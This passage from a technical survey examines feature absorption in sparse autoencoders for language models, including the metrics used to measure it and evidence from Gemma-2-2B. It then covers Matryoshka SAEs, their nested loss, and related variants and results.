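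Latent 1085 fires on "short" instead. It responds to variants of that word, such as "SHORT". Its decoder has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. However, it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. (Latent 6510 is silent on "short", so the comparison is presumably with its strength on other S-words.)

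To test whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set each latent to zero in turn. Removing latent 1085 lowered the score by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. But this experiment can't separate the effect of the latent's S component from that of the rest of its direction, and the model might work out the letter from the word's identity.

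They therefore repeated the ablation after removing the probe's direction from latent 1085, so that setting the latent to zero would leave its S component in place. The effect disappeared. A cosine of 0.12 means that the removed component makes up only about 1.4% of the latent direction's squared length, and what remains has a cosine of 0.99 with the original. The model's answer therefore depended on the small S component and not on the part specific to "short".

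### The absorption rate

To count such cases across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues defined an *absorption rate*, which they calculate for each letter in four steps:

1. Find the letter's main latents with k-sparse probing. These are the best single latent and any others that count as splits of the same letter.
2. Collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
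3. For each of these tokens, estimate how much the score would change if each latent were set to zero. The estimate uses integrated gradients, which adds up the score's gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent whose removal hurts the score most has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe's direction, and its effect exceeds the second-largest by at least 1.0.

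The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens that the probe correctly assigns to the letter. Because the main latents include splits, harmless splitting doesn't raise the rate.

The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. The cosine threshold mainly saves computation by excluding latents that are clearly unrelated to the letter. They expect nearly any value between 0 and 0.05 to work equally well, since the absorbing latents they found mostly had cosines of 0.05 to 0.15. They consider any threshold from 0.5 to 3.0 reasonable for the lead over the second-largest effect. Comparing the correct letter with its strongest competitor, instead of with the average of the other letters, gave slightly higher absorption rates but curves of nearly the same shape.

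In the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, the absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones, but showed no obvious pattern by layer. Which letters were affected varied widely between SAEs, so a low average doesn't guarantee that the latent for a particular letter is unaffected. Chanin and colleagues also trained their own SAEs, including TopK SAEs, on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They found absorption in every SAE they tested.

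The absorption rate covers only layers 0–17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. Around layer 18, the model moves the letter information from the word to the position where it will answer. After that, changing latents at the word no longer affects the answer, whether or not they absorb anything. Chanin and colleagues think absorption continues in the later layers, but they can't show it with this method.

The rate also misses milder forms of absorption. In the toy run with varying parent strength, the parent latent still fired at 0.22 alongside the child latent. A real token with this pattern would not count, because step 2 requires the main latents not to fire. A token on which two latents shared the parent's direction equally would not count either, because neither would have the required lead. Chanin and colleagues therefore regard the rate as a conservative estimate.

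### Projection instead of ablation

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs, replaced the ablation with a measurement that works at any layer. Chanin and Till implemented this part. Let $p$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length one. The activation $x$ contains the amount $x \cdot p$ of the letter's direction, and latent $i$ contributes

$$c_i = f_i(x)\; d_i \cdot p .$$

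The method considers tokens that the probe classifies correctly and on which the main latents together contribute less than $x \cdot p$. The other latents with a positive contribution count as absorbing, and the token's score is

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} c_i}{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} c_i + \sum_{\text{main}} c_i}.$$

All other tokens score 0. The final score is the average over the tokens that the probe classifies correctly, and it counts partial and shared absorption. In the toy example above, the parent latent contributes 0.22 and the child latent 0.78, so the token would score 0.78 instead of being ignored.

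The drawbacks are that the score no longer shows whether the model uses the contribution, and that it can count things that are not absorption. The method allows a minimum cosine and a minimum share of $x \cdot p$, but the published settings, −1 and 0, disable both, and the number of absorbing latents has no limit. Suppose the main latent contributes 8 of the 10 units in the activation, and fifty unrelated latents with slightly positive cosines together contribute the other 2. The token would score 0.2, although none of the fifty stands for a more specific concept.

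Papers also differ in which absorption scores they report and in whether higher or lower is better. *Feature Hedging* lists an "absorption fraction" in addition to the benchmark's main absorption score, for which lower is better. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, plot "absorption" and "full absorption" separately and treat higher values of both as better. Karvonen and colleagues subtract the score from 1 in their plots so that higher is better.

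Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs with 4,000 to 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160m, and absorption measured with this score again depended on width and sparsity. In Gemma, absorption increased with width for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and decreased as L0 rose. The patterns in Pythia were substantially different, which the researchers attribute to the smaller model's weaker representation of concepts such as spelling. The score is therefore only informative for models that perform the task well.

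It is unclear how much the absorption score varies by chance. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the SAEBench evaluations and found that two should not be used. It left out absorption because that metric diagnoses one specific failure instead of measuring general quality. Karvonen and colleagues say that absorption is one of the metrics that clearly separate designs, with margins of 30–40% for hierarchical designs. Gaps that large are probably real, but small ones are harder to trust without a similar audit.

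### How the criterion changes the result

In their study of 36 SAEs of Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues used a third criterion that combines parts of the other two. They attribute its thresholds to SAEBench, but the thresholds differ from the settings published there and may belong to a different SAEBench score.

| | Absorption rate | SAEBench score | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main latents | All silent | Contribute too little | All silent |
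| Absorbing latents | One, with a dominant effect on the answer | Any number | One, contributing at least 40% of $x \cdot p$ |
| Minimum cosine with the probe | 0.025 | None | 0.025 |
| Value for each token | 0 or 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 or 1 |

By this criterion, the 65,000-latent TopK SAEs with an L0 of 20–40 absorbed 22–32% of tokens, averaged over the letters. No TopK SAE with an L0 of 160 or more exceeded 2.4%, and no ReLU SAE exceeded 7.8%.

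Karvonen and colleagues found the opposite order, with ReLU SAEs scoring worse on absorption than every other design, although Zhang and colleagues took their 36 SAEs from the same benchmark. Their different criteria for absorption probably explain much of the disagreement. In ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, the letter's main latents fire on only 9–70% of its tokens, and usually no other latent takes over on the tokens they miss. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these SAEs have no latent for the letter. If the letter direction is spread thinly over many latents, the SAEBench score would count that as absorption, but a criterion that requires one latent to supply 40% of the direction would not. A low absorption rate by the stricter criterion can therefore mean that the SAE has no parent latent to absorb.

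High values of L0 are also less reassuring than the low rates suggest. These are the results for three TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents, where the parent latent is the best match for each letter:

| | L0 = 40 | L0 = 160 | L0 = 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed tokens, all letters pooled | 41% | 3% | 0% |
| Letters with at least half their tokens activating the same parent latent | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |
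| Precision of the parent latent | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| F1 of the parent latent | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

At an L0 of 640, absorption disappears because the parent latent fires on so many tokens that it no longer identifies a letter. The middle setting is the best of the three, but its latent still detects the letter poorly.

### Beyond spelling

All three criteria use first letters, which may be an unusual case because almost every token has a first letter and every latent for a word or word stem could absorb one. An absorption rate measured on letters doesn't necessarily apply to concepts such as sentiment or deception, which have fewer obvious child features.

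Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that absorption can be measured without a probe, which would make the measurement easier to extend, though researchers would still need labels for the concept. They calculated the share of a letter's tokens on which a more specific latent fires and no parent latent does. Across the TopK SAEs, this share had a correlation of 0.975 with their probe-based rate. The correlation rose to 0.993 when they also chose the parent latents without a probe, by comparing average activations on the letter's tokens with those on other tokens.

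In a small test on meaning in the same study, Zhang and colleagues wrote 16 lists of English words, such as weekdays, months and countries, and placed several of them in broader groups such as time and place. They compared the latent that best covered each list with the latent that best covered its group. In 60% of cases, neither latent's firing set contained the other's. When they replaced each list with a random subset of its group, this fell to 13%, so the small size of the lists doesn't fully explain the separation.

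This is consistent with absorption but doesn't establish it. Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the weekday latent contributes the "time" direction, as it would in absorption but not in an ordinary miss. Nabeshima's example is stronger evidence because the "Lily" latent's decoder did include the general "female" direction, but a single case doesn't show how often absorption occurs.

### Whether absorbing latents are children

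Zhang and colleagues tested the usual account of absorption, in which the absorbing latent represents a child of the parent latent's concept, as "short" is a child of "starts with S". They counted a latent as absorbing if it met their criterion on at least three test tokens, which gave 7,067 latents in 31 of the SAEs. They classed an absorbing latent as lying below its parent if the parent fired on at least 70% of the absorbing latent's tokens, and none of the 7,067 met this threshold. They conclude that absorption is an overlap between two separate concepts rather than a relation between a parent and its child.

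The definitions make part of this result almost inevitable. An absorbing latent fires on some tokens where its parent is silent, so the parent can't fire on all of the latent's tokens. The 70% threshold still allows a latent to count as both absorbing and below its parent. For example, a latent that fires on 100 tokens could absorb the letter on 25 of them while the parent fires on the other 75. None of the 7,067 latents met both conditions, which shows that the parents are silent on a large share of these latents' tokens.

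But the usual account also predicts this. Under full absorption, a parent latent doesn't fire where its true child fires, as in the disjoint dictionary, so we can't tell from the firing sets whether one concept contains the other.

First-letter labels don't depend on which latents fire, so they can show whether an absorbing latent fires only on tokens that start with its letter. About half of the tokens that activate the absorbing latents do not start with that letter. The clearest example comes from a TopK SAE with 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40. Its parent latent for S misses 682 test tokens that start with S. Other latents absorb 486 of these, and latent 2108 alone absorbs 306. Latent 2108 fires on 4,379 tokens, of which only 56% start with S. The rest contain "st" elsewhere, as in "estanding", "isStatic" and "RestController". The latent therefore tracks something like "contains st", which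 does not imply "starts with S".

Other absorbing latents respond to a meaning in several languages, such as "home", "hogar", "hjem" and "zuhause", the last of which doesn't start with H. This is good evidence that absorption can occur even when the child feature doesn't always imply the parent. It extends the toy result, where a child that occurred without its parent 5% of the time still caused partial absorption. Children that always imply their parent may still absorb it, and the 56% figure describes only one latent.

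Exceptions such as "estanding" are a problem for the simplest form of the sparsity argument. Latent 2108's decoder has a cosine of 0.476 with the probe for S, so it also adds a good deal of the "starts with S" direction on "estanding". If the model's activation lacks that direction there, the reconstruction is wrong. The model may, however, represent something broader than "starts with S". The parent latent behaves more like "s near the start", and the activation on "estanding" may well contain some of that direction.

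In TopK SAEs, the limit on active latents may also contribute to absorption by silencing a parent latent whose score is positive. Zhang and colleagues examined tokens where a more specific latent fired and the parent did not. With 20 active latents per input, the parent's score was positive on 85–96% of these tokens, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. However, the parent was usually far from being selected, with a median rank between 500 and 2,900 when 80 or more latents were active. This is compatible with the sparsity argument, in which the parent's encoder only has to subtract enough of the child to keep the parent out of the active set.

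Absorption is also usually spread over many latents, unlike in the latent 2108 example. In the 65,000-latent TopK SAE with an L0 of 40, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens. Catching the tokens that one letter's latent misses would therefore take dozens of other latents.

### Latents as detectors

A user who wants to detect a concept can train a linear probe or look for a latent. Absorption makes the latent worse, but it accounts for only part of the gap. The example of S allows a rough estimate. The parent latent has a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.76, so its F1 is about 0.76. The 682 missed tokens then imply a total of roughly 3,000 S-tokens and about 720 tokens on which the latent fires wrongly:

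| Change to the S latent | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.76 |
| Add the 486 absorbed tokens | 0.86 |
| Remove the wrong firings | 0.87 |

Even in an SAE where absorption is easy to find, the latent's imprecision hurts its performance about as much as absorption does. Much of this imprecision arises because the latent's concept differs from the label, and that difference would remain without absorption.

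The mismatch matters more across all 36 SAEs. For each letter, Zhang and colleagues took the smallest latent that covered at least 70% of its tokens. This latent matched the letter well in only 5% of cases. In 55%, it covered almost all of the letter's tokens, with a median recall of 0.97, but fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has. Their selection rule favours high recall, but choosing the latent with the best F1 instead still gave good matches in only 5% of cases.

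Only 19% of the tokens these latents missed were absorbed, though the figure was 50–71% for the wider TopK SAEs with an L0 of 80 or less. Many of the missed tokens that were not absorbed were non-English words. For example, the latents missed 84 Indonesian verbs starting with "ber" that the probe classified correctly, and only one was absorbed. Zhang and colleagues attribute these misses to the model's weak representation of the first letter of such words.

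Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by setting the latent for the true first letter to zero and giving the latent for another letter its usual activation. On average, this worked best in layers 7–9, in the narrower SAEs and at an L0 of 75–150, but it succeeded completely on some tokens and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce some of these failures, but the experiment did not sort them by cause.

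The evidence for concepts other than letters is less specific. Chanin's audit tested classifiers built on a few latents across 113 datasets, using a 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE at layer 12. Average accuracy was 0.763 with one latent and 0.800 with five. This improvement would be expected if specific latents filled the gaps in a general one, but it would also occur if the concept had split harmlessly or if several loosely related latents each added some information. It therefore can't be used to estimate how much harm absorption does.

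How well SAEs compare with other methods depends on the baseline. Karvonen and colleagues found that all their SAEs clearly outperformed classifiers built on the same number of individual coordinates of the model's activation, which scored 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. That baseline is weak because superposition makes single coordinates poor detectors, and a probe on the full activation is much stronger. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baseline methods beat SAEs on several of their tasks, and Chanin writes that recent work has questioned the quality of SAEs compared with supervised baselines.

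Using several latents also requires labels, because choosing the best five takes the same kind of labelled data as training a probe on the full activation. A latent can still help an analyst discover a concept that nobody thought to label.

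## Matryoshka sparse autoencoders

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to learn both the general latents of a narrow SAE and the specific latents of a wide one in a single dictionary. During training, the first few latents must reconstruct the input on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. A "female words" latent in the first group has to keep firing on "Lily" even if a later group has a latent for that name, because the first group must reconstruct "Lily" without the later latent.

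Nabeshima proposed the method in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, and Bart Bussmann and others published the same idea separately in the same month. They then wrote a joint paper, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025). The name, which refers to Russian nesting dolls, comes from Matryoshka representation learning, which trains embeddings that still work when a user keeps only their first few coordinates.

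### The nested loss

The designer chooses a list $\mathcal{M}$ of increasing sizes, the last of which is the full width. For each size $m$, the first $m$ latents form a *prefix* with its own reconstruction,

$$\hat{x}_m = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\,d_i ,$$

and the training loss adds up the errors of all the prefixes:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} w_m \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

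The latents that each prefix adds to the previous one form a *level*. Bussmann and colleagues set every weight $w_m$ to 1. For language models they used BatchTopK, which needs no sparsity term, and added a small auxiliary loss to keep latents from becoming permanently inactive.

All prefixes share one encoder, which runs once per input, so a latent has the same activation in every prefix that contains it. Training can therefore build the reconstructions cumulatively, adding the extra latents of each larger prefix in turn and recording the error after each step. With five prefixes, this took about 50% longer than training an ordinary SAE. After training, the SAE works like any other, and analysts normally use all of its latents.

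BatchTopK chooses the active latents from the whole dictionary, so no level has a fixed share of them. In one Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents, an average of 32 fired per token, and 22 of those were among the first 2,304, which make up about 6% of the dictionary.

Bussmann and colleagues fixed the prefix sizes in advance for their main experiments, while Nabeshima drew new sizes for every batch. Each batch used ten prefixes. One was always the full dictionary, and the sizes of the other nine came from a distribution that favours short prefixes. Nabeshima also reordered the latents at every batch, moving those that contributed most to the reconstruction towards the front.

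### Why the parent latent keeps firing

A simplified calculation explains the effect, using the parent direction $f_1$, the child direction $f_2$ and the degree of absorption $\delta$ from the absorption proof. Suppose that the parent's latent belongs to an inner prefix and the child's latent doesn't. On an input with both features, the parent latent fires at $1-\delta$, and the child latent supplies the rest of the parent's direction. The prefix has no child latent, so its squared error is

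$$\lVert f_1 + f_2 - (1-\delta)f_1 \rVert^2 = 1 + \delta^2 .$$

The 1 is the missing child, which this prefix can't represent whatever $\delta$ is. The $\delta^2$ comes from absorption. In exchange, absorption lowers the L1 penalty by $\lambda\delta$. If the prefix loss has weight $w$, the net change in the loss on each such input is $w\delta^2 - \lambda\delta$, which is lowest at

$$\delta = \frac{\lambda}{2w},$$

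or at 1 if $\lambda \ge 2w$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $w = 1$, $\delta$ settles at 0.05, so the "starts with S" latent fires at 0.95 on "short" instead of falling silent. The frequency of the child multiplies both terms and cancels out, so a rare child is no more likely to be absorbed than a common one.

If several prefixes contain the parent but not the child, their weights add up. For $\lambda = 0.1$ and prefix weights of 1, except where noted, the calculation gives:

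| Position of the two latents | $w$ | $\delta$ | Parent latent on child inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same level | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Adjacent levels, prefix weight 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Adjacent levels | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| First and fifth level | 4 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The calculation holds the parent latent's decoder at $f_1$, which rules out hedging. It also applies the sparsity penalty once, whereas Nabeshima's loss applies a penalty for every prefix, so the L1 saving counts once for each prefix that contains the parent. With five prefixes, the parent in the first level and the child in the second, $\delta$ would be $2.5\lambda$, or 0.25 instead of 0.05.

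Other sparsity rules change the threshold. Under an L0 penalty, weakening the parent latent slightly doesn't reduce the penalty. Silencing it reduces the penalty by $\lambda$ but adds $w$ to the prefix losses, so absorption lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ exceeds $w$. Under BatchTopK, silencing the parent lets another latent activate, which helps only if that latent removes more error than the parent's absence adds across all the prefixes. Under L1, a small incentive to absorb general features remains, although Bussmann and colleagues describe the design as leaving none. Only a strong sparsity penalty or a low prefix weight would make this incentive large.

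### Latents in the same level

If the parent and child latents are in the same level, every prefix contains both or neither. No prefix has to reconstruct the parent feature without the child latent, so the $\delta^2$ term disappears and the loss favours full absorption, as it does in an ordinary SAE. This applies to any parent and child that are both in the outermost level, which holds more than half of the dictionary (34,816 of 65,536 latents) in the SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues trained.

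Random prefixes don't fully solve this, because a sampled prefix rarely ends between two neighbouring latents. Nabeshima suspected that this lets absorption persist when the child occurs about as often as the parent occurs without the child, and doubted that adding more prefixes per batch would help. By a rough calculation, if nine prefix lengths were drawn uniformly from 25,000, a parent and child would need to be about 140 places apart for the average $w$ to reach 0.05. Below that value, the formula gives full absorption at $\lambda = 0.1$. Nabeshima's distribution favours short prefixes, so the required distance is smaller at the front of the dictionary and larger at the back.

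General latents tend to end up in the inner levels because a short prefix lowers its error most by covering common or strong features, but nothing in the loss assigns parents to those levels. The squared error a latent removes grows with the square of its feature's strength. In the earlier estimate for Gemma-2-2B, the part of the activation specific to "short" was about eight times as strong as the "starts with S" part, so a latent for the word removes about 64 times as much squared error whenever it fires. A word that makes up more than 1/64 of all S-word occurrences could therefore take a place ahead of "starts with S".

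When the child latent comes before the parent latent, the loss encourages absorption. A prefix that contains only the child latent has an error of $(1-\delta)^2$ on inputs with both features, which is lowest when the child latent writes the whole of the parent's direction. The absorption that remains in Matryoshka SAEs should therefore occur mostly in strong, common child features. The published scores can't confirm this because they average over words.

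### Toy trees and children's stories

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data whose features form a tree, where a feature can occur only if its parent does. The data had 20 dimensions, and the SAEs had as many latents as there were features. An ordinary SAE showed the usual absorption pattern. In the Matryoshka SAE, parent latents kept firing, and the decoder directions nearly matched the true features.

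Nabeshima obtained the same result with features whose strength varied by about 5%. The parent latents also fired slightly more strongly when a child feature was present, which Nabeshima listed as an open question. Hedging would produce this effect, because a parent latent that has taken in some of the child's direction activates more strongly when the child is present.

On the TinyStories model, Nabeshima's ordinary SAE with 25,000 latents lacked the general latent for female words that the 300-latent SAE had. A Matryoshka SAE with the same width and L0 as the larger SAE had a general latent for female words, along with separate latents for Lily and Sue. The activations of this general latent had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the one in the 300-latent SAE.

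To check whether this was typical, Nabeshima took every latent in several small ordinary SAEs and used correlation to find its best match in each large SAE. At the same L0, the average match was better in the Matryoshka SAE for most locations in the model, at least for the smaller reference SAEs. The exceptions were the output of the first attention layer and the residual stream before the first block. The comparison uses the small SAEs as the standard, but narrow SAEs hedge, so a good match shows that the Matryoshka SAE has kept a general latent, possibly along with the impurities of the small SAE's latent.

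Nabeshima still found apparent cases of absorption in the Matryoshka SAEs, though they seemed rarer. Some latents' weaker activations also seemed harder to interpret than in ordinary SAEs.

### Results on Gemma-2-2B

Bussmann and colleagues then trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents, prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, and L0 values from 20 to 320. They compared them with six other designs, trained on the same data in the same order, using the tests in SAEBench. At an L0 of 40, the results for the closest comparison were:

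| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka with BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption score (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The difference in absorption is too large to be a side effect of a small change in training. But the SAEBench score measures only whether parent latents contribute too little, so a hedged parent latent that fires too strongly gets a perfect score. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that they tested absorption mainly on first letters and mostly in one language model.

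The other tests measure whether individual latents represent separate concepts. In the sparse probing test, a classifier uses the single best latent for each of 35 tasks, such as identifying a profession, a language or the sentiment of a text. Matryoshka SAEs did better than BatchTopK SAEs at every sparsity level, and better than all the other designs when few latents were active.

Two tests involve removing concepts. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every nurse is female. Researchers set the latents for gender to zero and measure how much better the classifier recognises professions. In targeted probe perturbation, they remove the latents for one class and check whether this harms the classifier for that class but not those for other classes. Matryoshka SAEs clearly outperformed all six alternatives on both tests.

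The decoder directions of Matryoshka SAEs were also less alike. A meta-SAE, which rebuilds decoder directions from a small shared set, explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka SAE's directions and 55% in a BatchTopK SAE's. This suggests that fewer latents combine other latents' concepts. The Matryoshka SAEs' scores on almost every test stayed stable or improved as the SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other designs often got worse. An analyst would have less reason to train SAEs of several widths and choose among them.

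Results were less favourable on models that play board games, where researchers know which board features the model should represent and can compare latents with them. On a small chess model, Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as the other designs up to an L0 of 150 and slightly worse above that. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so an L0 of 150 is a large share of them. This may explain the decline at high L0, but not the lack of any gain at low L0. Board features may offer less opportunity for absorption than the first letters of words.

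### The cost in reconstruction

Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately than ordinary SAEs with the same width and L0. In Gemma, they explained two percentage points less variance at an L0 of 40. In the TinyStories model, Nabeshima's Matryoshka SAEs often performed like ordinary SAEs 0.4 times their size (about 10,000 latents for a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000).

Nabeshima argues that the Matryoshka SAE's worse reconstruction is to be expected, as do Bussmann and colleagues. Absorption reduces the number of active latents, so an SAE that avoids it must use more of them or leave out part of the activation. In their view, comparing reconstruction at equal L0 therefore favours the SAE with more absorption. Bussmann and colleagues add that when they ran the language model on the reconstructed activations, its predictions suffered about as much with either design, especially at larger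 L0 values. The Matryoshka SAE may thus lose parts of the activation that have little effect on the model's predictions.

The reply justifies some loss of reconstruction accuracy, but it doesn't show that removing absorption causes all of it. The inner prefixes also pull general latents away from the directions that would serve the full dictionary best, which would lower accuracy too. Whatever its cause, the loss is a drawback for applications that need precise reconstructions, as Bussmann and colleagues concede.

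### Hedging in the inner levels

*Feature Hedging* describes Matryoshka SAEs as reducing absorption but increasing hedging, because each inner prefix is a narrow SAE and narrow SAEs hedge. The first level used by Bussmann and colleagues has 2,048 latents, within the range where *Feature Hedging* measured the most hedging in Gemma-2-2B.

Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder, and absorption subtracts some. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose a *balance Matryoshka SAE*, with the weights $w_m$ chosen so that the two effects cancel. Setting every weight to 1 gives the standard Matryoshka SAE, and setting all but the outermost to 0 gives an ordinary SAE.

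They tested this on a toy model with one parent feature, present in 25% of inputs, and three child features, each present in 15% of the inputs that contained the parent. The inner prefix contained only the parent's latent. With an inner weight of 0, the parent latent showed absorption. When they trained the inner latent without influence from the outer loss, it hedged. With a weight of 0.25, the SAE represented all four features almost perfectly. They started training from the correct dictionary, so this result shows that the balanced solution is stable, but not that training would find it.

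In a second version, the three children were present in 2%, 20% and 50% of the inputs containing the parent. With the best single weight, about 0.17, the parent latent still hedged slightly towards the most common child and lost some activation to the rarest. Hedging increases the more often a child appears with the parent, so no single weight works for every child. The researchers suggest learning a separate coefficient for each latent but did not test this.

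For Gemma-2-2B, they trained SAEs with levels ending at 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents and an L0 of 40. The outermost weight was 1, and each inner weight was a fixed multiple of the next one out. A multiplier of 0.75, for example, gives weights of about 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1. They trained ten SAEs for each multiplier to compare the differences with the variation between training runs.

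A multiplier of about 0.75 gave better results than an ordinary or standard Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, targeted probe perturbation and feature splitting, and it still did well on absorption. But spurious correlation removal improved at higher multipliers. Targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal are both erasure tests that should measure whether concepts have separate latents, and the researchers couldn't explain why their results differed.

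An ablation by Bussmann and colleagues had already pointed to the same trade-off. They weighted each prefix by its share of new latents, so with five levels each weight was roughly half the next. This harmed the language model's predictions less than equal weights did, but it worsened absorption and spurious correlation removal, so they kept equal weights. In another variant, each level learned to correct the levels inside it without influencing them. Absorption improved at low L0, but sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and the language model's predictions got worse. This result would be expected from hedging, because nothing in this variant counteracts the inner levels' tendency to behave like narrow SAEs.

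### Choosing the levels

The designer has to choose how many levels there are and how large each should be, and the training objective gives no guidance. Bussmann and colleagues compared three, five and ten levels at 65,536 latents:

| Levels | Compared with five levels |
|---|---|
| Three | Better language-model predictions; worse absorption and spurious correlation removal |
| Ten | Slightly better absorption; much worse language-model predictions and automatic interpretability scores |

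More levels put more boundaries between parents and children, which raises $w$ in the calculation above, but they also add constraints that the full dictionary has to satisfy. Bussmann and colleagues concluded that the exact number of levels isn't critical and that five is a reasonable compromise. Sampling the sizes at random gave similar results, with slightly worse sparse probing and spurious correlation removal at about 16,000 latents. Random sampling still requires choosing a distribution, which Nabeshima had not tuned much.

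*CFM* (2026), a vision model that describes image patches through concepts, uses an SAE with 8,192 latents in six levels. The smallest level holds 0.8% of the latents and the largest about 54%.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes an SAE for iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. The SAE's levels have 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 latents, chosen to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the dataset. To place a latent in the taxonomy, the researchers took the 16 images that activated it most and found the most specific group that each pair shared. Latents in later levels tended to correspond to more specific groups, as intended. This doesn't show that the three latents in the first level correspond to the three kingdoms. It also doesn't show that matching the counts helped, because any Matryoshka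 SAE should place more general latents first.

No such count exists for most language-model features. Even if one did, levels of the right size wouldn't guarantee that a boundary separates each parent from its children.

### Nested sparsity instead of nested dictionaries

The name "Matryoshka SAE" also refers to a different design. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, studied CLIP, a model that represents images and texts in a shared space. Their SAE always uses the full dictionary. What varies is the number of latents allowed to fire. For each input, training keeps the strongest latent, then the strongest two, four, eight and so on, and adds up the reconstruction errors:

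$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{i} \alpha_i \lVert x - \hat{x}^{(k_i)} \rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $\hat{x}^{(k_i)}$ is the reconstruction from the $k_i$ highest-scoring latents, and the weights $\alpha_i$ are either all equal or larger for smaller $k_i$. The latents kept at one value of $k$ are also kept at every larger value. But the ranking of latents depends on the input, so no latent belongs permanently to an inner level.

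The loss at small $k$ rewards absorption, whereas the loss on a small prefix penalises it. In the invented example, "short" has activation $f_1 + f_2$. At $k = 1$, a faithful dictionary can reconstruct only one of the two directions, which leaves an error of 1, while an absorbed dictionary reconstructs both with the "short" latent and leaves no error. Zaigrajew and colleagues did not measure absorption and mention it only as one possible reason why their decoder directions aren't perfectly perpendicular.

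Their evidence concerns the balance between sparsity and reconstruction. With 6,144 latents, the version that emphasises small $k$ left 0.7% of the variance unexplained, with about 83% of latents inactive. A TopK SAE with $k = 256$ left 1.1% unexplained, with 90% inactive. Taken literally, 83% inactive means about 1,050 active latents for an embedding of 768 numbers, far more than in the language-model SAEs discussed here. That count is uncertain because the TopK figure doesn't match its $k$. With 256 of 6,144 latents active, about 96% should be inactive, not 90%.

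Zaigrajew and colleagues also reconstructed image embeddings from increasing numbers of latents, strongest first, and found that the accuracy of Matryoshka SAEs kept improving where that of TopK SAEs levelled off. They take this as evidence of hierarchical structure. The result shows that one SAE can work at many sparsity levels, but a latent that fires strongly on an image doesn't necessarily represent a more general concept than one that fires weakly.

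### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind adopted nested dictionaries for its second large release of open SAEs. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with up to about a million latents for selected layers. The SAEs use JumpReLU with a penalty that pulls the number of active latents towards a target. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, "a version of Matryoshka loss" was added because of earlier evidence that it reduces absorption. Google DeepMind (2025) also presented Matryoshka training as one of the release's main technical advances.

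The technical paper contains little new evidence about the method. It doesn't report prefix sizes or weights, or absorption scores. It evaluates reconstruction, firing rates and automatic interpretability, but doesn't compare the results with those of SAEs trained without the Matryoshka loss. In a list of open problems, McDougall and colleagues ask whether Matryoshka SAEs help to resolve feature splitting.

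They report that early latents in a Gemma 3 1B SAE fire much more often than later ones, although frequency doesn't always fall from one latent to the next. This is consistent with an order from general to specific, but frequency alone can't establish that order, because frequent latents could also be hedged mixtures or have no clear meaning.

McDougall and colleagues also made practical use of the ordering. Training SAEs that cover several layers at once takes a lot of compute, so they initialized the training with a prefix of latents from each of several SAEs already trained on single layers. Many of these latents repeated the same concept at different layers, so they went through the layers in order and, for each latent they chose, excluded the most similar latents in later layers.

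For the release, McDougall and colleagues also added a penalty on latents that fire very often, which may work against the nested loss. An aggressive version of the penalty eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. Some of these may have been uninterpretable, but a parent latent for a very common concept, such as "this token is a noun", would need to fire that often to cover all its inputs. The Matryoshka loss encourages such a latent to do so, while the frequency penalty encourages it to leave some inputs to other latents.

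## Designs that build parent–child links into the dictionary

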